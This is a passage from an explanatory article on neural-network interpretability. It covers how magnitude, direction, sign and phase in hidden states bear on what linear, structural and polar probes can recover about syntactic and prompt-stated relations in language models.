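# Magnitude, direction, sign and phase in hidden states: what magnitude-only probes miss

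## Magnitude, direction, sign and phase in a hidden state

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers, and each layer passes lists of numbers to the next. A hidden state is the list for one piece of the input at one layer. The pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words) in a language model and small square patches in many image models. The list has a fixed length in a given model, such as 768 numbers in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. It is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin of a space with one dimension for each number.

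A hidden state is a vector, with a length and a direction, and researchers can measure either to find out what the state contains. Several common measurements keep only a magnitude, such as the length of a vector, the distance between two vectors or the absolute value of a coordinate. Whether these measurements lose information, especially about how the things in an input relate to each other, is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one about what trained networks do.

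Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the hidden state grows by addition. Each layer has two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's state separately. Neither component replaces the state. Each computes a vector and adds it to what was there before, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write out:

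state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's first representation plus everything the components have added since. The sum depends on the directions of the outputs as well as their lengths. Two outputs of length 5 add up to a vector of length 10 if they point the same way, but cancel to zero if they point in opposite directions.

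Residual-stream vectors also tend to get longer through the layers, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Transformers therefore contain normalization layers (LayerNorm or RMSNorm), which rescale a state to a standard size before the next component uses it. This removes much of the overall length from the component's input, but the length of the stream itself still limits how far a new addition can turn it.

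### Five strengths and their counterparts

The length of a vector, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. Four other pairs similarly separate a strength from a counterpart.

| Strength | Counterpart | Two cases with the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a vector | Unit vector | (3, 4) and (4, 3): both have length 5 |
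| Distance between two states | Direction of their difference | Differences (2, 1) and (−2, −1): both have length √5 |
| Absolute value of a coordinate | Sign of the coordinate | 0.7 and −0.7 |
| Fourier amplitude | Phase | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0): every amplitude is the same |
| Non-negative strength of a latent | Signed strength | −2 and −5: both become 0 |

The fourth row involves a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of regular waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is where in its cycle it starts. Moving the single 1 in the table one place to the right changes only phases, so the phases encode its position. A complex number has the same two parts, a distance from zero and an angle. For a real number the angle can only be 0 degrees (positive) or 180 degrees (negative), so sign is the simplest case of phase.

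The last row comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, each multiplied by a strength. A latent is one such direction with its strength. The usual design sets negative strengths to zero, so a latent's strength is 0 both when its direction is missing from the state and when the state points the opposite way. A second latent with the opposite direction can distinguish these cases.

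Unlike a vector's length, the sign of a single coordinate depends on the choice of axes. Inside an MLP, an operation such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) acts on each coordinate separately, and this gives the individual axes a meaning. Barez and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no such operation. If so, one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the computation. The rotation could change the sign of many coordinates, but it would preserve every length and distance.

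### Linear probes use direction and sign

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from hidden states. The property might be a word's part of speech, or whether a sentence is true. A linear probe, the simplest kind, has a list of weights w of the same size as the hidden state h, and one further number b. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the products and adds b. The result has a second, geometric form:

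w·h + b = |w| |h| cos θ + b

Here |w| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. For a yes-or-no property, a positive score means yes.

The formula multiplies the length of the hidden state by the cosine of its angle with w, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite direction). With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the state (3, 4) scores −1 and the state (4, 3) scores +1, although both have length 5. Replacing h with −h also flips the sign of w·h. An ordinary linear probe therefore depends on direction as well as length, so its successes are not evidence that magnitudes suffice.

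A magnitude-only readout discards direction, sign or phase before making a prediction. Even a large, flexible network is magnitude-only if its only input is |h|. Some methods fall in between. A structural probe applies a linear map and then keeps only the distances between the mapped word vectors, while a polar probe also keeps the direction of the difference between them.

Linear probes are so common because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. Barez and colleagues state its strong form as the claim that a hidden state is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a strength that may be positive or negative. In the weak form, this holds for only some concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the directions as unit vectors, so the multipliers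 alone determine the strength. The success of linear probes supports the weak form, as do experiments in which adding one direction to a state changes a model's behaviour. Cases such as days and months count against the strong form, because some models arrange them on circles, which a single direction cannot capture. Yao and colleagues add that "linear" covers several claims that people conflate: that a constant offset links pairs of states, that a weighted sum can recover a property, and that a state is a sum of parts.

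In this literature, the "strength" of a concept is easy to confuse with the length of a hidden state. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes strength as the size of the state's projection onto a direction. A very long vector at right angles to that direction has a projection of zero.

### The invariance argument

Suppose a readout f is unchanged by some transformation T, so that f(T(h)) = f(h) for every hidden state h. Then any prediction computed from f(h) is the same for h and T(h). If the right answers for h and T(h) differ, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, and neither more training data nor a bigger model on top of the readout will change that.

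Yao and colleagues list which transformations preserve which commonly used measurements. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and distances. Enlarging every vector by the same factor changes lengths and distances but preserves angles. A general invertible linear map, which may stretch one axis and squeeze another, preserves none of these.

Let a = (1, 0) and b = (3, 1) be the hidden states of two words, with a relation that runs from the first word to the second. The difference b − a is (2, 1), and its length is √(4 + 1) = √5. The reverse difference a − b is (−2, −1), which has the same length. The transformation T exchanges the two words, so it leaves the distance between them unchanged. One might learn from the distance that the words are linked, but not which word the relation starts from. A linear readout of the difference with weights (1, 0) distinguishes the two orders, giving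 2 for b − a and −2 for a − b.

The argument is exact, but it covers less than it may seem to. It applies only if everything that the readout receives stays the same. In the example a has length 1 and b has length √10, so a readout that received both lengths in order, along with the distance, could tell the two orders apart. If the subjects of verbs tended to have shorter vectors than the objects, lengths alone would predict who does what. Distances to fixed reference points give away even more. For any weights w,

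|h + w|² − |h − w|² = 4 w·h

so the distances from a state to the two points w and −w together contain the whole score of a linear probe. A claim that distances lose direction has to specify distances between what.

A readout of unit vectors also loses information. It cannot distinguish a state from its double, because doubling a state leaves its unit vector unchanged. Only experiments can show whether a real network ever produces two states with equal magnitudes and different meanings, since the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

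Where in the network one measures length also matters. Attention matches tokens using vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues observe that, in ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply every query by a factor and divide every key by the same factor without changing any output. Two sets of weights can therefore compute exactly the same function with queries of different lengths. This rescaling does not change the residual stream.

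### Relations and categories

"The cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" contain the same words, so a list of what is present (a cat, a mouse, some chasing) fits both sentences, as does a list of kinds (two animals, two nouns, a verb). Such lists give category information. The sentences differ in who chases whom. Relational information is what a hidden state holds about which things are linked, by which relation and in which order, beyond the fact that they are present.

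Swapping cat and mouse reverses the relation but doesn't change which items are present, so the invariance argument is a particular problem for relational information. A readout may do very well on categories and still be useless for order. However, a network can also encode a category by sign, for instance with positive film reviews on one side of zero and negative ones on the other. Taking the absolute value would destroy that category just as it destroys order.

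A measure that keeps direction can also miss relations. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with a passive version that kept the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that swapped them ("The author saved the lawyer"). They used the cosine of the angle between hidden states to measure their similarity in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and a model called Persimmon. The similarity of the hidden states depended on grammatical construction, whereas people judged similarity by the roles. The researchers found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units, though some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention component) captured it reliably.

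Cosine similarity depends only on direction, yet it still missed the roles here. A single score for a whole state reflects everything the state contains, so a small component for roles could easily go undetected. The four models are small by 2026 standards, and the study excluded models further trained on human feedback, so it is better evidence about overall similarity as a measure than about what today's systems can represent.

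### What a probe's accuracy needs beside it

A highly accurate probe may have learned the task with little help from structure in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict these labels from the same hidden states. The probe can only succeed at this control task by memorizing words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

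For parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers above, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. When the probes had to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, and 93.0% on a control task that attached each word at random to itself, to the first word or to the last. Even the simpler bilinear probe, which scores pairs of states, had a selectivity of only 6.6 points. A high score on a relational task is therefore hard to interpret without the same probe's score on arbitrary links.

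Researchers still use the method, with controls for the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when patched into a run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recovering position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, so position alone can't explain why a probe outscores it. All 50 probes did, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

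The other baseline is a network with the same design and random weights. It has learned nothing, but its hidden states still carry traces of the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows a probe that predicts the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy from a BERT with random weights. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studies a network that designs molecules, probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so the probes were insensitive to what training had achieved. A method can also score well above this baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for meaningful features in the raw coordinates of language models, reports a detection score of 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for the same architecture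 with random weights.

### Decodable and used

Even a probe that passes both tests shows only that the information can be decoded from the hidden state. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state during a run and observe the output.

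Linear probes can succeed on states that don't affect a model's answer and fail on states that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count squares and rectangles. In its last layers, probes recovered the count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' states from one image's run into another's left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, yet transplanting their states could flip the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. When a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time.

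Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a single truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the latents that the probe weights most heavily and those to which the model's own "True" or "False" answer is most sensitive. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing 16 of the shared latents flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally sized set found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. On held-out statements the gap between shared and probe-only latents was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only latents also had some effect on the answers.

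A common intervention, amnesic probing, deletes from a hidden state whatever lies along a probe's direction:

new h = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

If the model then does worse at its task, the deleted information probably contributed. The model may also perform just as well as before because it has a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. The deletion can also change both the direction and the length of the whole state. With w = (1, 0), for example, the state (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), and its length drops from √10 to 1.

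## Syntax trees: distance against direction between words

Grammar is convenient for testing what distances between hidden states lose, because linguists have annotated thousands of sentences with the relations between their words. The usual annotation is a dependency tree, in which each link joins a head to a dependent and is labeled with its type, such as subject, object or determiner. In "Cats chase mice", the verb "chase" is the root of the tree and the head of two links, one to its subject, "cats", and one to its object, "mice". To recover a link completely, a readout has to detect it and identify its head and type.

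The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, and it can differ greatly from their distance in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an explanatory post about the first probe below, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are neighbours in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are only one link apart because it is the chef who was out of food.

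### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between hidden states match distances in the tree. A hidden state has to hold much besides grammar, so they did not expect the raw distances to match. Their structural probe first applies a linear map, B, which can stretch some directions of the space and flatten others:

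predicted distance between words i and j = |B(h_i − h_j)|²

Here h_i and h_j are the hidden states of the two words. Training changes only B and leaves the language model as it is. For every pair of words in a sentence, it compares the prediction with the annotated tree, and it minimizes the average error:

structural loss = average of | tree distance − |B(h_i − h_j)|² |

To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. They then measure the share of annotated links that appear in this tree, ignoring which word in each link is the head and what type of link it is.

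Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it worked better in practice. The geometry suggests why. If two links form a path, with vectors a and b, the squared distance from one end to the other is

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 a·b

If each link has length 1, this equals 2, the correct tree distance, only if a·b = 0, meaning the links are at right angles. The same reasoning extends to longer paths, so a structural probe with no error would put every link in a sentence at right angles to every other.

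On newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, the probe recovered 81.7% of links from layer 16 of BERT-large and 77.0% from the first layer of ELMo. Linking each word to the next recovers 48.9%. With an untrained network layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe recovered 59.8%, so much of the tree structure it finds comes from training. Increasing the probe's output beyond 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 56% to 67% across 13 language models on a corpus of web text. Because the corpora and annotation schemes differ, the lower scores don't show a decline.

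### Recovering heads from lengths

Because the distance between two words is the same in either order, the structural probe's tree has links without heads or types.

The missing heads can be recovered from an undirected tree once the root is known, because every link points away from the root. A tree of n words therefore leaves only n possibilities. Hewitt and Manning found the root with another magnitude, the squared length |Bh|² of a single word's state under a second trained map, which predicts how many links separate the word from the root. The word with the smallest value was the correct root in 90.1% of sentences for layer 16 of BERT-large. For any link, the word with the larger value is the dependent.

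Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, reimplemented a probe that combines the two maps. With a multilingual version of BERT, it identified the correct head for about 70% of words on average across 13 collections of annotated sentences, most of them in different languages. The probe uses only distances and lengths. It can recover which of two linked words is the head, but not the type of relation between them.

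A reader needs the link types to tell who does what to whom. The trees for "Cats chase mice" and "Mice chase cats" have the same root, the same heads and the same distances between words. They differ only in which noun has the subject link and which has the object link.

### The polar probe

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that models represent the type and order of a syntactic relation by the direction from one word to the other. Their polar probe reads a relation from both the distance and the direction between the words, just as polar coordinates locate a point by a distance and an angle.

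The probe starts from the same difference as the structural probe, the edge vector s = h_i − h_j, and applies a linear map B. The new element is an angular loss, which compares links with each other. For two links with edge vectors s and s′, the target is 1 if they have the same type and 0 if they have different types:

angular loss = average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − target)²

The loss is zero when all subject links point the same way and all object links point at right angles to them. If two subject links are 60 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.25 to the sum. The lengths of the edge vectors don't affect this loss. This training is called contrastive because the map learns from comparisons between examples.

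The loss only makes sense if every edge vector is computed in the same order, for instance always head minus dependent. Otherwise two subject links could point in opposite directions merely because one sentence has the verb first. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) restates the loss with this order made explicit, as a factor of +1 or −1 on each edge vector. The annotations therefore supply the order of each training link as well as its type.

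After training, the researchers average the mapped edge vectors of each relation type to get a prototype, V. To classify a new pair of linked words, the probe computes the cosine of B(h_i − h_j) with every prototype and picks the type with the largest absolute value. It has to ignore the sign at this stage because which word is the head is still unknown. The head is the first word if the chosen type's cosine is positive and the second if it is negative. A readout that kept only the absolute value would still identify the relation type but not the head.

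A single map has to serve both purposes, so training minimizes a joint loss:

joint loss = structural loss + λ × angular loss

Diego-Simón and colleagues set λ to 10. The structural part covers all pairs of words in a sentence, and the angular part covers only linked pairs.

### One sentence through both probes

Suppose B maps the words of "Cats chase mice" to points in a plane, with "cats" at (0, 1), "chase" at (1, 1) and "mice" at (1, 0). Let the subject prototype be (1, 0) and the object prototype be (0, 1), each representing the head's position minus the dependent's.

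| Pair (first minus second) | Mapped difference | Squared length | Cosine with subject | Cosine with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats − chase | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| chase − mice | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cats − mice | (−1, 1) | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The structural probe uses only the squared lengths, which match the tree distances of 1, 1 and 2. The minimum spanning tree is the two links of length 1. The polar probe finds the same links, then uses the cosines to determine each link's type and head. For the first pair, the cosine with the subject prototype has the largest absolute value, so the type is subject, and its negative sign means that the second word, "chase", is the head. For the second pair, the type is object, and the positive sign means that the first word, again "chase", is the head.

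A word's hidden state depends on its sentence, so in "Mice chase cats", "mice" would be at (0, 1) and "cats" at (1, 0). All three distances between words stay the same, so the structural probe returns the same tree as before. The difference cats − chase is now (0, −1), which the polar probe classifies as an object link with "chase" as its head.

The two parts of the joint loss can conflict in longer sentences. "The cat chases the mouse" contains two determiner links, and the angular loss would give them the same direction. If both have the same mapped edge vector d, the first "the" lies at cat − d and the second at mouse − d. The difference between them is cat − mouse, which has a squared length of 2, although the two determiners are four links apart in the tree. The structural loss would instead put the two links at right angles, so no map can satisfy both losses. However, linked words are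 still the closest pairs in the sentence, so the spanning tree is unchanged. This is consistent with Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that the polar probe recovers as many links as the structural probe, but no more.

### Relation types in trained networks

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probes on the English Web Treebank, a collection of 16,622 annotated sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and similar sources. After they removed sentences with web or email addresses, 11,827 remained for training and 1,869 for testing. The hidden states came from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which predict the next word, and BERT-large, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides.

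To measure whether links of the same type point the same way, they computed the area under the curve (AUC) for 10,000 test links at layer 16. The AUC is the probability that a random pair of links of the same type has a higher cosine than a random pair of different types, so 50% is chance.

| Readout | Trained network | Relation labels in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar probe | Yes | Yes | 95% |
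| Raw activations, no map | Yes | No | 80% |
| Structural probe's map | Yes | No | 74% |
| Polar probe, random weights | No | Yes | 50% |

Every row of the table compares directions. The 74% comes from the cosines between edge vectors after the structural probe's map, though the probe itself uses only their lengths. The gap between 74% and 95% is therefore the difference between a map trained on distances and one trained on types as well, not the gain from adding direction to a distance readout. Even an ideal distance readout can't tell "Cats chase mice" from "Mice chase cats", because it gets the same tree for both.

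The labeled attachment score is stricter because it counts the share of links for which a probe gets both the head and the type right. At layer 16, the polar probe reached 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, its scores were about 1.9 times those of the structural probe. BERT-large's advantage over the two larger models may come from its access to the words on both sides of each word. In "Cats chase mice", Llama and Mistral compute the state for "cats" before they process the verb, so that state can't reflect what the cats do.

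Diego-Simón and colleagues also built 100 sentences in which a main clause stays the same while other material interrupts it, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional projection, the words of the main clause formed almost the same shape with and without the interruption. The probe did best with 128 output dimensions, far fewer than Llama-2-7B's 4,096. Both results suggest a fairly compact and consistent code, at least for sentences of this kind.

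### Why raw activations beat the structural probe

Surprisingly, a map designed to find syntax makes relation types harder to distinguish than they are in the raw activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the 80% for raw activations to word class. Nouns cluster together in the space, as do determiners, so the difference between a noun and its determiner tends to have a similar direction in every sentence. A readout can identify many determiner links from this direction alone.

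Training a map on distance can weaken that signal in two ways. Linked words often belong to different classes, and the structural probe has to bring them close together. If a large gap separates nouns from determiners in the raw space, the probe can shorten it by flattening the direction that distinguishes them. A perfect structural probe would also put the two determiner links of "The cat chases the mouse" at 90 degrees to each other, whereas the AUC is higher when such links are parallel. Either effect could account for the drop from 80% to 74%, though Diego-Simón and colleagues did not test them separately.

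The distance-trained space still keeps much information about relation types. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) plotted head-minus-dependent vectors after applying a structural probe's map. The vectors formed clusters that largely agreed with the annotated relation types, and English subjects fell near French subjects, although neither the model nor the probe had received any relation labels. The plots used t-SNE, which mainly preserves close neighbours, so they can show clear clusters even when the AUC over all pairs is modest.

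Word class cannot explain everything the polar probe finds. Subject and object links both usually join a verb to a noun, so subtracting the noun's class from the verb's gives the same result for both. Yet in the projection Diego-Simón and colleagues show, subject, object and determiner links point in three different directions. The separation of subjects from objects is better evidence for relational information than the 95% average, which also includes the many links that can be identified from word class alone.

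### How much the labels contribute

The polar probe is the only one of the four readouts with both a trained network and relation labels. The 50% for random weights shows that labels alone don't produce the result, but random weights are a weak baseline. Chi and colleagues built a stronger one for the structural probe by randomizing the attention layers and keeping the trained word vectors. It recovered 52.9% of links on average over 11 languages, compared with 76.8% for the trained model. A polar probe on a similar baseline could use word class and would probably score above chance.

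Comparing the polar probe with another probe that also receives labels would isolate the benefit of reading directions between words. DepProbe, by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, allows a rough comparison. It finds links with a structural probe but predicts each link's type with a linear classifier that receives only the dependent's hidden state. For "Cats chase mice", the classifier must predict "subject" from the state of "cats" without comparing it to the verb. On the English Web Treebank, it was right 86% of the time at layer 7 of multilingual BERT. The full DepProbe's labeled attachment score averaged 60% over the 13 collections, with a best of 73%. Diego-Simón and colleagues say their own results match DepProbe's. The models and the treatment of punctuation differ, so small gaps between the two probes' scores mean little.

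If a single word's state gives the type so often, direction between words may not be where the model stores it. The algebra of the polar probe leaves this open. For a prototype V, the product that determines the cosine splits into two parts:

V·B(h_i − h_j) = V·Bh_i − V·Bh_j

Each part is a linear score for one word, so apart from the division by lengths, the polar probe's evidence for "subject" is the difference between two single-word probe scores. A model could produce the same geometry by marking each noun as a subject or an object in that noun's hidden state, without separately encoding the link between the words.

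Much of the gain from 74% to 95% therefore plausibly comes from training on labels. Direction and sign must still preserve the types in some form, because the scores are for sentences outside the training set and labels can't add information that the hidden states lack. The results are weaker support for the more specific claim that models use a polar coordinate system.

### Where both probes fail

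A score averaged over a whole corpus can hide systematic errors, because most links in English join words that are close together. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore tested both probes on the same web corpus and on 80,000 artificial sentences. They varied the number of words between subject and verb, the depth of nesting and the presence of distracting nouns. They checked whether the spanning tree contained the correct link, ignoring which word was the head and what type of link it was, so the tests concern the distance half of the polar code.

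Word proximity had the largest effect. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words between subject and verb were enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. The researchers suggest that the polar probe's additional training on types makes it rely less on superficial cues.

The probes also did worse on deeply nested links, and for links ten levels deep in the tree they were about as accurate as raw activations. But the distance between two words in the sentence could matter more than their depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did better on the most deeply nested subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", which are next to each other, than on the outer pairs. How predictable a word was from its context made little difference to accuracy.

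The polar probe made errors even on sentences with a single prepositional phrase. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it often linked the verb to both "mouse" and "cat", and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones for sentences like this. The error was more common when the two nouns agreed in number, so that "cat" was also a possible subject for "moves". Ungrammatical verb forms made it even more common, as they do in human readers, though people rarely misunderstand a sentence this simple. BERT-large made the error somewhat less often.

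The probes may cause some of these failures. Most links in the training corpus join adjacent words, which could teach a probe to favour neighbours, and a linear map would distort any syntax that the model stores on a curved surface. The researchers also consider that the language models may represent some sentences incorrectly. Both probes did much better than a baseline that predicts links from word positions, which is evidence against a pure word-order shortcut. In the earlier multilingual work by Chi and colleagues, structural probes trained on languages that put adjectives before nouns also recovered 86% of French links with the adjective after the noun, compared with 84% with the adjective before it.

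Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, followed up the proximity result by scoring structural probes separately on 42 relation types. In all five models they tested, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, scores fell in the same steep way over the first few words as the distance between the linked words grew. Objects were easier to recover than subjects. Links between whole clauses, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest. Rarity didn't explain this, since some equally rare relations scored far higher.

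For BERT-base, a relation's typical distance, the spread of its distances and the variety of its heads together accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between relation types. Other things being equal, accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower for relations whose words were typically 2.7 times as far apart. It was also about 8 points lower for each doubling in the effective variety of head words, counting similar words as partly the same.

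Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax, since an abstract code for "subject" would work equally well for any verb. The probe could also produce this pattern, because a single linear map has to give every link the right length, which is harder when the heads are scattered over the space. Vigneaux and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the models use the syntactic structure these probes detect.

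## Relations stated in a prompt

English grammar appears in almost every sentence of a language model's training text, but the model can get some relations only from the prompt, such as who is whose father in an invented family. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the polar code, in which distance encodes whether a relation exists and direction encodes its type and order, extends to such relations.

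### Five domains

The researchers generated small random networks of entities and relations, and described each network in simple sentences.

| Domain | Example | Exact polar layout in flat space? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered variables | x is greater than z | Yes |
| Spatial layouts | The ball is left of the plane | Yes |
| Thematic roles (who does what to whom) | The pilot follows the teacher | Yes, by selection |
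| Family trees | Amelia is the mother of James | No |
| Metro maps | The mall is one stop after the lake on line A | No |

For thematic roles, they included only networks that fit the code. They left out a circle in which the pilot follows the teacher, the teacher follows the farmer and the farmer follows the pilot, because three equal steps in one direction can't return to their starting point.

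A probe could infer relations from word order, so the researchers listed the relations in each description in random order and chose at random between two equivalent wordings, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". Related entities still tend to appear close together, since no sentence mentions an unrelated pair. To remove this cue, the researchers added a list of the entities in a fixed order after the description ("Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?") and probed the names in that list. Unlike the early words in the syntax experiments, these names come after all the relevant text, so their states can reflect the whole description.

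Unlike the syntactic version, the probe uses only the rank order of distances and learns one prototype direction for each relation type along with the map. For each domain and layer, the researchers trained it on 30 networks with 20 descriptions each and tested it on 50 new networks with 30 descriptions each.

### Scores for existence and type

Both scores are rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists put their items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The existence score compares the probe's distances with the number of links between each pair of entities. The type score compares the probe's cosines with the correct value for each pair and relation type. That value is +1 if the relation runs from the first entity to the second, −1 if it runs the other way and 0 if it doesn't link them.

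In Llama-3.1-8B, the existence and type scores both peaked around layers 12 to 15 of 32. The existence score reached about 0.80, and the type score reached 0.50 to 0.70, depending on the domain. In an untrained copy of the model, both scores stayed near 0 at every layer.

The table of correct entries contains each linked pair in both orders, once as +1 and once as −1. A distance is the same in both orders, so it would score exactly 0 on relation type. All of the type score therefore comes from signed direction.

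The type score also has a ceiling below 1, because most of the correct entries are tied at 0. A network with four entities, three links and two relation types has 24 entries, of which 18 are 0. A probe can rank every +1 above every 0 and every 0 above every −1 and still get a correlation of only 0.76 if it gives the 18 zero entries slightly different cosines. So scores of 0.50 to 0.70 may be closer to the maximum than they look.

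The type score partly reflects information other than the relations themselves. For family trees, it was already fairly high in the early layers, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to gender cues in the names. If Amelia is someone's parent, her name alone shows that the relation is "mother". Metro maps had lower type scores than the other domains, and their scores peaked later.

Much of the performance comes from the learned map. Prototypes trained on the raw hidden states had existence scores close to chance, and their type scores were high only for spatial layouts and family trees. About 32 dimensions of the mapped space were enough for most of the performance, and two dimensions gave the best type score for ordered variables.

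### Larger networks and new words

Both scores fell as the researchers added entities. For thematic roles and metro maps, two more entities cut the type score by more than half. The lower ceiling can explain only a small part of this drop, because with six entities and five links the ceiling in the example falls by only about 15%, from 0.76 to 0.65. The task also becomes much harder, since the number of possible networks grows quickly with the number of entities.

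The probe handled new wordings fairly well, such as "assists" in place of "helps". New names lowered its scores much more, although the scores stayed well above the random baseline. One possible reason for the drop is that the difference between two hidden states also contains the difference between the names. The training data had only 13 names per domain, so the map only had to learn to ignore differences among those 13. Probes trained on the simple spatial descriptions also worked on more natural ones, including text in Italian, Spanish and French.

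Scores rose gradually over nine training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also rose with model size in Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Question answering and steering

To test whether the geometry is related to what the model can answer, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B one question about each of 500 networks, such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" They compared the probe's errors with the model's score for the correct answer. Larger type errors correlated with lower scores, but existence errors showed no such correlation. This makes sense for such questions, because if y is in the middle of the order, it has a neighbour on each side at the same distance, and only the direction distinguishes the larger from the smaller.

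A correlation could arise because some descriptions are harder for both the probe and the model. The steering test is more direct. It converts a relation's prototype p into a vector v in the model's own space, using the pseudo-inverse of the probe's map, and adds it to the hidden state of the correct answer's token:

new h = h + α s v

Here α sets the strength, and s is +1 for the positive prototype or −1 for the negative one. In the middle layers, the positive prototype raised the probability of the correct answer and the negative one lowered it. The two edits have the same length, so their effects differ because of the sign.

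The steering test is stronger evidence than probing alone, and the syntactic work had no comparable test. However, almost any direction that affects an answer will have opposite effects when reversed, at least for small edits, so the sign reversal is less informative than the finding that the positive prototype reliably helped. The test compares only the two signs, without random vectors of equal length to show how specific the effect is to the prototypes. The edit also moves one entity relative to all the others, changing both distances and directions, so it can't separate the two halves of the polar code.

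### Relations that don't fit in flat space

In an exact polar code, each relation is a fixed step in space, and following several relations in turn means adding their steps. Not all family relations can be encoded this way.

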